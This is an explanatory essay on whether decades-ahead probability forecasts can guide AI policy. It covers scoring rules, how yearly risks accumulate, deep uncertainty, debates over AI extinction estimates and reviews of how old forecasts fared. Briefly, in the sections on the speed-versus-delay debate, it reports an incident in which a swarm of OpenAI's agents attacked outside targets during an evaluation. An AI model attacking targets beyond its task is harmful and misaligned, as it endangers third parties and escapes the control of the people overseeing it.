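# Forecasting transformative technologies over decades: can probabilities guide judgements of risk and benefit?

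## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Long-range technology forecasting means judging what a technology will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what it will change ten to forty years from now. Governments and companies rely on such judgements when they fund research or write safety rules. Technologies on the scale of the steam engine or electricity are the hardest to forecast, because early choices may shape their effects for decades and nobody understands well what will drive those effects. People now argue most sharply about artificial intelligence (AI).

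In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He expects great benefits from AI and believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also fears that companies will lose control of their systems, or that criminals will use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would let researchers greatly reduce the danger. Two months later Anthropic delayed the most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). At the same time, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal conditions on development, including compulsory audits and speed limits on AI that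 builds its own successors.

Others would choose differently. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research paused as soon as possible. He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reports the opposing view of President Donald Trump, who warns that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage.

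A government deciding whether to speed up AI, slow it down or attach conditions to it would want to know when AI will reach the relevant abilities, how large the benefits and harms will be, and how probable the harms are. It would also want to know how its choice would affect each of these. With those answers, it could calculate the expected value of each option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

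Forecasts rarely help decision-makers judge how their own choices would change the outcome. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) think this is partly why officials have made so little use of forecasts, since a decision-maker who is told that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns almost nothing about whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. Amodei similarly criticises people who picture AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the chance depends heavily on how people build the technology.

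ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to forecast the effect of an American slowdown. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans' lead. Suppose that following is worth about six months of progress, and that American companies hold each new model back for six months longer. Chinese companies would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. These numbers are rough, and the result depends on how much Chinese progress really comes from following. But someone deciding whether to delay releases would find this kind of forecast much more useful than a date for when China will catch up.

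### Probability forecasts and how to score them

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the chance that a stated event will happen by a stated date. An example is "There is a 30% chance that world output grows by more than 10% in some year before 2045", because anyone can check in 2045 whether that happened. "AI will transform the economy" is not a probability forecast, since it gives no probability or date. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, which is a little under twenty years in the 2045 example.

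Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Someone who compares AI with electricity will start from a different base rate than someone who compares it with nuclear weapons, and neither comparison is obviously right.

A single outcome shows little about whether a probability was good, because events with a 20% chance sometimes happen. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen.

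Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the usual measure of accuracy in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its most common form today, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over forecasts, so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

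Under this rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event is 90% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.09. Rounding up to 100% or hedging down to 80% raises it to 0.10. The score also improves when a forecaster can better distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration alone doesn't measure. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. An equally calibrated colleague who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest scores 0.09.

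Weather forecasters can check their forecasts the next day, but someone who gives a probability for 2060 must wait more than three decades for a single score. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. Hindcasting partly solves this problem by giving a forecasting method only the data available at some past date and scoring it on what followed. This works for a formula but less well for a person, who cannot forget how things turned out.

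### How a yearly risk adds up

Small yearly risks matter over long horizons, and people are bad at adding them up. If the chance of a disaster in any one year is f, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − f. The chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − f) multiplied by itself T times, so the chance of at least one disaster is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a constant 1% chance each year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years and a 63% chance in 100. At 0.1% a year, the chance over 30 years is about 3%. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe two mistaken shortcuts. Given a 1% chance each year, some people add the yearly probabilities and get 100% for a century, while others average them and get 1%. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people underestimate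 how fast such risks accumulate.

The formula is exact only if the yearly risk is constant and each year is independent of the others. Neither condition fits a new technology well. If the risk is 1% a year for ten years and safety work then cuts it to 0.1%, the total over 30 years is about 11%, less than half of what a constant 1% would give. Amodei's case for gaining a year or two depends on being able to reduce the risk in this way.

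Uncertainty about the true rate also means that a forecaster can't treat the years as independent, because each year without the event is slight evidence for a lower rate. For example, she might think that annual rates of 1% and 0.1% are equally likely. Over 100 years, these rates give probabilities of 63% and 9.5%, so her overall probability is about 36%. Putting the average rate of 0.55% into the formula would give 42%, which is too high because it ignores the evidence from years without the event.

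But it is only weak evidence. The chance of 30 years without a disaster is 74% at the higher rate and 97% at the lower one, so a clean record of that length favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. Two people whose estimates of a technology's yearly danger differ tenfold could watch it for 30 years without incident and still have no strong reason to change their minds.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

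In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they cannot. A casino faces risk in his sense, while an inventor wondering whether anyone will want her machine faces uncertainty. Imprecise probability falls between one exact number and no number at all. It uses a range or set of probabilities instead of a single one, such as "between 0.1% and 1% a year", which over 30 years becomes "between 3% and 26%".

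Warren Walker and other policy analysts have since replaced Knight's single distinction with a scale. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with everyday examples. At Level 1, the past is such a good guide that people don't measure the uncertainty, as when they expect the post to come tomorrow. At Level 2, people can attach probabilities to what may happen, as a shopper roughly can when picking a supermarket queue. At Level 3, they can list a few plausible futures but cannot say how likely each is, so they keep an umbrella in the car. Planners at this level usually write scenarios. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could go, and it may or may not be given a probability.

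Level 4 is deep uncertainty. At Level 4a people can still sketch many plausible futures, while at Level 4b they know only that they do not know. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND study by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, gives the standard definition. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model of how things work, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. Disagreement alone is enough, so a government is still deeply uncertain if it listens to two experts who are each quite sure of a different probability.

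A die sits at Level 2 in its purest form, since everyone accepts both the model and the one-in-six.

Next year's gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, is also mostly Level 2, because economists can use a long record of past errors to estimate the forecast's margin of error. But the outcome can fall far outside that margin. The speed and depth of the 2008–2009 slump surprised policymakers, and Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, admitted that he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works.

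The cost of solar power in 2045 is harder to assign to a level. An analyst can use decades of price data to extend the trend and put a margin of error around it, which is Level 2. But that margin is only as reliable as the assumption that whatever drove costs down will keep doing so for another twenty years. An analyst who doubts that assumption is at Level 3 or 4a.

The effects of AI in 2060 meet every part of the definition of Level 4. Experts disagree about whether AI that does AI research would set off runaway progress, how probable disaster is, and how to weigh faster cures against lost jobs or lost control. People not yet born will make some of the decisions that determine these effects.

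How far ahead a forecast looks does not by itself determine its level of uncertainty. Everyone who will be over 40 in 2060 is already alive, so demographers can estimate their number fairly well. Forecasters can also mistake deep uncertainty for shallow uncertainty. Marchau and colleagues recount that most of the studies forecasting passenger traffic through the Channel Tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines and changes in ferry prices. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecast. Widening the margin of error around the same models would not have revealed that they omitted competition from airlines.

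Analysts disagree about whether a probability for a Level 4 question means anything, and some would rather do without one. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that predictions can hinder good decisions in such conditions and favours looking for a robust choice, which is an option that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if it may not be the best in any of them.

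### What exactly is the forecast about?

Much of the disagreement over dates arises because people have different events in mind. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that keeps improving, spreads across the economy, and prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Transformative AI must meet a higher standard, changing the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters sometimes define it by a measurable outcome, such as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth.

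The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes what a system can do, regardless of its effects. Definitions vary, but Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. AI could therefore become a general-purpose technology without being transformative, and AGI could exist in a laboratory before it transformed anything.

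Wording alone can change a forecast by nearly 70 years. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the same review cites, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for an even chance of the full automation of labour was 2116, although many readers would consider the two nearly the same.

Even with an agreed definition, a forecaster may be predicting when a capability will first exist, when people will use it widely, or when society will have measurably changed. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effects. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

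The gaps between these dates can be long. American manufacturing as a whole became more productive only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and the chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory around it, so the ChatGPT figure is better evidence of how fast use spreads than of how soon society changes.

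The gaps matter for the choice between speed and delay because harm and benefit need not arrive together. Amodei was alarmed partly by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets during an evaluation. This could happen without any customer using the agents, because the capability already existed. By contrast, a cure for a major disease does little good until doctors have tested it and patients can get it, which may be years after an AI system first proposes the molecule.

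## Arguments over whether decades-ahead probabilities mean anything

There have been no AI catastrophes, so nobody can calculate the chance of one by 2060 from how often they have happened. People who give a probability anyway usually mean it as a measure of how strongly they believe it will happen. Bayesians think such degrees of belief should follow the laws of probability and change as evidence comes in. In their view, a probability for 2060 means the same kind of thing as a probability of rain tomorrow, though the evidence for it may be far weaker.

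### The Bayesian case for giving a number

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that most probabilities have no numerical value. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey answered a few years later that one can measure how strongly a person believes something by the bets they would take. Suppose an official can choose between winning $100 if AI does most office work by 2045 and winning $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. If she prefers the urn, she must think the AI event less than 30% likely. If she has no preference when only 20 of the 100 balls are red, her degree of belief is 20%.

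The next step is to show that these numbers must be consistent with each other. Suppose her fair price, at which she would buy or sell, is $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and also $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. Anyone can sell her both tickets for $120, and she will get back only $100 whether or not the event happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and she can avoid it only if her two prices add up to $100. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey presented the laws of probability as a condition of consistency for people who maximise expected utility, which is expected value measured by how much the person cares about each outcome.

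The statistician Leonard Savage completed the argument in 1954. He listed seven rules for preferences, one of which requires a person to be able to compare any two options. He then proved that anyone who follows all seven will choose as if they held a single set of probabilities and maximised expected utility. Savage offered the rules as advice that a reasonable person would accept on reflection, and didn't claim that people always follow them.

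Bayesians argue that people who refuse to state a probability still act as though they had one. Suppose a minister can spend $1 billion on a safety measure that would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster. The measure is worth buying if the disaster is more than 1% likely without it. If she turns it down because "nobody can know the odds", she has acted as though the chance were below 1%.

This is a good reason to ask the minister what she believes, but it proves less than Bayesians sometimes claim. Her choice is consistent with a belief of 0.5% and with a belief of one in a million. An observer could infer a single number only from many choices that all obey Savage's rules. The Dutch book argument doesn't show that she needs a single number either. If she refuses to pay more than $40 for a ticket or to sell it for less than $60, nobody can trap her into a sure loss. In a thesis on scientific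 uncertainty, Bradley criticises both kinds of argument but accepts that people often have to act before the uncertainty is resolved. Engineers, for instance, must design flood defences before they know how flood patterns will change.

### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known challenge to Savage came from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. Ellsberg describes an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each of four bets pays $100 if the right colour comes out.

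| Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people choose red when offered the first two bets and "black or yellow" when offered the last two. Each choice seems sensible because it avoids the unknown odds. But no set of probabilities fits both choices. A Bayesian who chooses red over black must think red is more likely than black. If she then chooses "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", she must think black is more likely than red, because yellow counts equally towards both bets.

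Ellsberg wanted to know whether people would stand by these choices after thinking them over, so he tried the bets on some leading decision theorists. The economist Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's rules, but Savage himself broke them. Ellsberg concluded that people who break the rules act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, though they do not expect the worst.

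Later experiments often reproduce the pattern, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites several that found it less common than people had thought, including Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve's *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*. A less radical explanation is that people may suspect the urn is rigged, since someone who offers a bet in ordinary life often knows more than the person taking it. They could then make the usual choices while holding ordinary probabilities. A Bayesian can also say that clever people make mistakes, but that reply is awkward for Savage, because his own test was whether reasonable people would want to follow the rules on reflection, and some of them did not.

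Long-range forecasting also involves more uncertainty than the urn. People drawing from the urn know that it contains between 0 and 60 black balls, but forecasters have no agreed limits for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2060.

### Using a range, and what it costs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an imprecise probability to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion. The members all give a 50% chance of heads for a coin known to be fair, but their answers range from 0 to 100% for a coin that might have any bias. Assigning both coins a single probability of 50% would hide how much more is known about the fair one.

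Bayesians reply that the difference shows up in how each belief would change. Someone who starts by thinking every possible bias equally likely should raise her probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to 67% after seeing one head. If she has already seen 50 heads and 50 tails, one more head should raise it only to about 50.5%. This fairly answers the objection that a single number hides the quality of the evidence, provided that forecasters say how easily their number would change. It doesn't justify preferring to bet on the fair coin, since both bets still have the same expected value.

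There isn't always a neutral probability for someone who knows nothing, either. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a new technology's performance will double at a steady pace, between once a year and once a decade. If she treats every doubling time from one to ten years as equally likely, the chance that it doubles in under five years is 44%. If she treats every rate from 0.1 to 1 doubling a year as equally likely, the chance is 89%, even though both descriptions cover the same possibilities. The encyclopedia gives a similar example from climate science, where researchers can describe ice in clouds by how fast it falls or by how long it stays up. Using a set of probabilities avoids having to pick one description as neutral.

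But someone who uses a range of probabilities may be unable to rank her options. Suppose the chance of a $100 billion disaster is between 1% and 20%, and a measure that would prevent it costs $5 billion. The expected net benefit runs from a loss of $4 billion to a gain of $15 billion, so she can't say whether the measure is better than doing nothing. If the price falls by $1 billion, she still can't say. She therefore isn't indifferent between the two, because an indifferent person would buy the measure after any price cut.

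The philosopher Adam Elga has shown how using a range of probabilities can lead to bad choices. In his example, someone is offered a bet that loses $10 if an event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, then a second bet with the payoffs reversed. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But if she puts the event's probability between 10% and 80%, each bet has an expected loss at one end of the range, and a rule that allows her to refuse such bets allows her to refuse both. Defenders of ranges therefore need a further rule for choosing, and they disagree about which one.

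### Can anyone forecast a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued more directly against long-range forecasts in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, so nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on those discoveries.

Popper is clearly right that nobody can predict a discovery, if that means stating what it will be. A person who could fully describe how a future AI system will work would already have invented it. But people can predict that somebody will find a cheaper way to make solar panels without knowing how. Popper accepted that his argument allowed some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under given conditions.

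Forecasts of totals and averages are often accurate even when individual discoveries are unpredictable, because they depend on many discoveries at once. Imagine that 100 independent projects each have an even chance of cutting the cost of a technology by a small amount. Nobody can say which will succeed, but there is about a 95% chance that between 40 and 60 of them will. If all the progress depends on one project with an even chance, knowing the average helps little. Real projects also fail together, for example when funding is cut, so the true 95% range is wider than 40 to 60.

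Popper's argument is therefore a weak objection to forecasts of how much computing power companies will use to train AI in 2035. It is a much stronger objection to forecasts of whether people will be able to control an AI system whose design nobody has thought of yet, because the answer may depend on the details of the design. A forecaster can still give a probability, but she can't get it by working through how the system will behave.

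### Which past cases count?

The choice of reference class can change a forecast even when everyone agrees on the facts. The United States used nuclear weapons in war in 1945, and no country has done so since. Counting every year from 1945 to 2025 gives one year of use in 81, or about 1.2% a year, which implies a 31% chance of use over 30 years. But in 1945 only one country had the bomb, so nobody could retaliate with one. If forecasters exclude that year as a poor guide to the present, the observed frequency is zero.

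The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every serious account of probability, including the Bayesian one. A Bayesian who reports her own degree of belief doesn't have to name a reference class, but she still needs a reason to weight one set of past cases more than another. For Hájek, probabilities are always relative to some condition, so "1.2% a year, counting from 1945" and "zero, counting from 1946" can both be correct, and a government still has to decide which to act on.

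The reference class problem also affects car insurance, so it can't by itself show that long-range probabilities are meaningless. How serious it is depends on how far apart the plausible answers are. A car insurer might get estimates that differ by 20% or so depending on which drivers it counts, and it can tolerate that. A forecaster extending a long-running trend is often in a similar position, because she can use past errors in forecasting the same quantity as her reference class. She must still choose how many years to include and assume that the causes of the trend won't change. For an event with no close precedent, the plausible answers may differ by a factor of a thousand.

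### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Bayesian calculations begin with a list of everything that might happen, and an outcome missing from the list gets no probability. In one of Elga's examples, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Someone asked how likely the next object is to be toothpaste would struggle even to list what else might be in the bag.

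The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed a rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism, for revising probabilities when a person becomes aware of a new possible outcome. The person gives the new outcome some probability but keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Imagine a planner in the 1980s who gave a 75% chance that the Channel Tunnel would carry the most passengers between England and France and a 25% chance that the ferries would. He then realises that cheap airlines might beat both, and gives that a 20% chance. Under the rule, he lowers the tunnel to 60% and the ferries to 20%, which keeps the ratio at three to one.

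The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) object that becoming aware of a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of those already considered. If cheap flights would mostly attract people who had planned to take the train, the planner should lower his odds on the tunnel relative to the ferries. He would struggle to prepare for surprises by reserving 10% for "something else", because he has no obvious way to choose that figure and can't say how good or bad the something else would be, which he needs to know to calculate an expected value.

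Unawareness is a bigger problem for weighing up a technology's effects than for forecasting a measured quantity such as output or price. World output will either grow by more than 10% in some year before 2045 or it won't, whatever unexpected inventions appear. A forecaster who misses an important cause may give a bad probability, but she has still considered both outcomes. Someone trying to list all the benefits and harms of AI by 2060 will almost certainly leave some out.

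### Are AI extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, apply several of these doubts to estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. They object that governments might restrict people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify. They do not object to such forecasts in principle, or to academics and companies making them.

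They consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is induction from past cases, but they find no suitable reference class. People have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. They think we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

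The second is deduction from a theory. This works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how often large impacts happen by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have seen, and scientists can use nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Some forecasters estimate how much computing AGI needs by comparing it with the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not settle whether people could control AGI.

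Plenty of data may not be enough either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends the line relating an attack's death toll to its frequency up to the whole human population. This gives a chance of about three in a billion that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. If the line curved very slightly downwards beyond the observed attacks, the chance could be a thousand times smaller.

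That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which people might trust if she had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting extinction, and that ordinary scoring barely penalises exaggerating small risks. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1%, her expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.0001. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two forecasters apart by Brier score with 95% confidence would take around a trillion forecasts.

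They go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable, because forecasts of rare events can be checked separately. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If her forecasts were right, there was only about a 5% chance of that result. A few hundred resolved forecasts of unlikely events could expose a habit of exaggeration. It would still be unclear how much that showed about her forecast of extinction, and this is the stronger part of their argument.

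They also suspect that forecasters lean towards high probabilities. People who fear AI may be more likely to take up AI forecasting, and the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that happens. But a forecaster who gives equal weight to 10% and 0.001% gets her best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%. That is also the right number for an expected-value calculation, so the scoring rule doesn't bias her forecast in a way that would mislead someone doing that calculation.

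Perhaps the most worrying evidence is that people's answers can change enormously with how the question is asked. titotal reports a survey in which 912 college graduates gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers told them the odds of some rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. At least one answer in each pair must be wildly wrong. These were members of the public, so the result may overstate how much the wording would affect experts' answers, but it is a strong reason not to treat a survey answer as a settled belief.

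### Replies to the sceptics

People who defend explicit probabilities say that others can hold a forecaster to a number. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. Commentators who wrote that Russia "probably" wouldn't invade are harder to score. But this question resolved within months, and a forecaster who gives a number for 2060 is accountable before then only if she also says what she expects to see along the way and how each event would change her estimate.

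Defenders also argue that describing a risk in words involves the same guesswork but hides it. A person who calls the risk "negligible" has some rough idea of its size, but readers may take the word to mean one in a hundred or one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that numbers confuse people too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of AI doom at 15% and described herself as an optimist. Most people would struggle to see those odds as optimistic. Still, her listeners could notice the mismatch only because she had given a number.

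How accurate a probability must be depends on what it is for. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that a cost-benefit calculation needs a fairly accurate probability, while a government setting priorities may only need to know which of two risks is larger. They warn that a wrong or overconfident number can be worse than none. They also discuss an estimate, made with 90% confidence, that the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the chance over 30 years would be between 0.03% and 89%. Rowe and Beard think the high upper end is a reason to pay more attention to the risk, though an official might dismiss the estimate because the range is so wide.

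The most serious objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that unreliable estimates are just as bad a basis for believing the risk is small. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Several readers of their essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and why policies shouldn't also have to work well if the risk is high.

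Narayanan and Kapoor's defence is that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is. One could equally argue that companies should justify exposing everyone else to a danger, as the builders of a nuclear power station must. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a later essay by the pair, relies more on making society resilient to whatever goes wrong, which depends less on settling the probability of catastrophe.

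Events have since given both sides new arguments. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could say that very little evidence was likely to change anyone's mind about extinction. By September 2026 Amodei could point to the attack by OpenAI's agents. Anyone can examine that incident without first accepting a probability of extinction, and it is the kind of public reason that could justify compulsory audits. It is much weaker support for the years of slowdown that Lifland wants, because that case depends on how likely such failures are to grow into a catastrophe, which no one has yet seen happen.

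## How forecasts of twenty years and more have turned out

Checking every forecast in a large set of old ones, including the dull ones, is a fairer test of long-range forecasting than citing a few examples. People who argue about whether it works usually cite a few that look prescient or foolish, depending on which side they take.

Luke Muehlhauser examined how past long-range forecasts had turned out for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how far it could trust the forecasts behind its own grants. He chose 17 reports published between 1964 and 2000, favouring authors who had put in serious effort and written for demanding readers such as national governments. The results therefore reflect the work of careful institutions and may overstate how accurate forecasters are in general. He hired a consultancy, Bryce Space and Technology, to check the forecasts against what had happened.

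### Checking 435 old forecasts

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) extracted 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. They came from 16 of the 17 reports, as the other only cited other people's forecasts. Her team established the outcomes of 435. They usually counted a forecast as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon. For example, a forecast made in 1990 that an event would happen in 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

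By that rule 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%.

| Subject | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 56 of 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 47 of 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 10 of 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 17 of 91 | 19% |

Success rates were similar for short and long forecasts, at 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones, but longer forecasts were allowed larger errors. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine, so an eight-year error counted as a failure for the first and a success for the second. The similar rates therefore don't show that 2050 is as easy to forecast as 2036.

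Mullins also found that forecasts extending a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for forecasts from expert panels. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, and the trend forecasts came from three reports with success rates of 20%, 43% and 68%. These are too few reports to tell whether the difference came from the methods or from the reports' authors and subjects.

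She concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. Her test can't support this for the expert panels, because she tested only whether a method did significantly worse than guessing. After she removed some outliers, the panels scored 17%, which is lower than 21%, though not significantly. Most of the other methods did clearly beat guessing, but picking dates at random over several decades is a low standard.

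The scoring rule was sometimes too harsh. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. Mullins's team marked the forecast as a failure because the share had reached 55% too early, in 1985. Other forecasts, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, described no event that could be dated. Muehlhauser, who paid for the study, advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it. The 35% is better read as a score under one rule than as the share of long-range forecasts that come true.

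### Why the old records teach so little

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser gave seven reasons for his disappointment, and most of them apply to any collection of old forecasts.

Many forecasts are too vague to judge. The RAND experts of 1964 expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The network that became the internet was growing throughout that period, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The same panel expected the army to have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The bazooka dates from 1942, so Mullins's team suspected that it had misunderstood the forecast.

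Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Mullins found figures for other years but not for 2000, and the sources left unclear what counts as a city.

The old forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. The old studies usually didn't compare the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the previous trend or polling educated people. Without that comparison, a good record may only mean that the predictions were easy, such as predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion.

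His other reasons concern what we could learn even from a clean record. Few of the original studies included a plan to check their forecasts, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. Few let a reader work out why one forecaster did better than another. And a foundation that writes hurried forecasts about its own grants may be more or less accurate than a UN agency projecting city populations.

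### American energy use in 2000

Forecasts of energy use avoid the first two problems, because the forecast is a number and the government measures the outcome. In the 1960s and 1970s, dozens of American forecasters projected energy use to the year 2000. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, compared these forecasts with actual use in 2000, which was 103 exajoules. One exajoule is about the amount of energy that 30 large power stations produce in a year.

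| Forecast | Predicted use in 2000 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | 141 | 37% too high |
| Last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 | 95% too high |
| Its revision, 1975 | 172 | 67% too high |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | 63% too high |

The official forecast assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year, much as it had for two decades. Even a modest error in the growth rate compounds over a generation, so that after 28 years energy use would be almost twice as high with annual growth of 3.6% as with 1.2%.

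The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 made energy expensive, and Americans learned to produce more with less of it, which forecasters had not expected the economy to be able to do. Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast, written after the first shock, is the most instructive because they assumed roughly the oil and electricity prices that Americans paid in 2000 and still overestimated energy use by more than 60%. Their model relied on past relationships between prices and energy use, and it made too little allowance for new technology to change them.

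An analyst who tried to be cautious by using the middle of the published forecasts, or even their whole range, would also have done badly, because actual use was at the very bottom of the range that the US Department of Energy had collected. When forecasters share an assumption, their agreement is weak evidence that it is true.

A forecast can also be right by luck. The 1963 study was almost exactly right about 1980 because it put growth too low in the 1960s and then missed the slowdown of the 1970s, and these two errors cancelled out, though they no longer did by 2000. Amory Lovins, an advocate of renewable energy, came very close to the right total for 2000 when almost everyone else was far too high. But his scenario included no nuclear power and had energy use falling at the end of the century, when it was rising by 1.7% a year. He was right about the point he cared about most, that efficiency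 could hold down demand, but wrong about much of the rest.

### What Tetlock showed about five years

None of these energy forecasts gave a probability. The main source on forecasts that do is the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom many people cite for the claim that forecasting more than five years ahead is useless.

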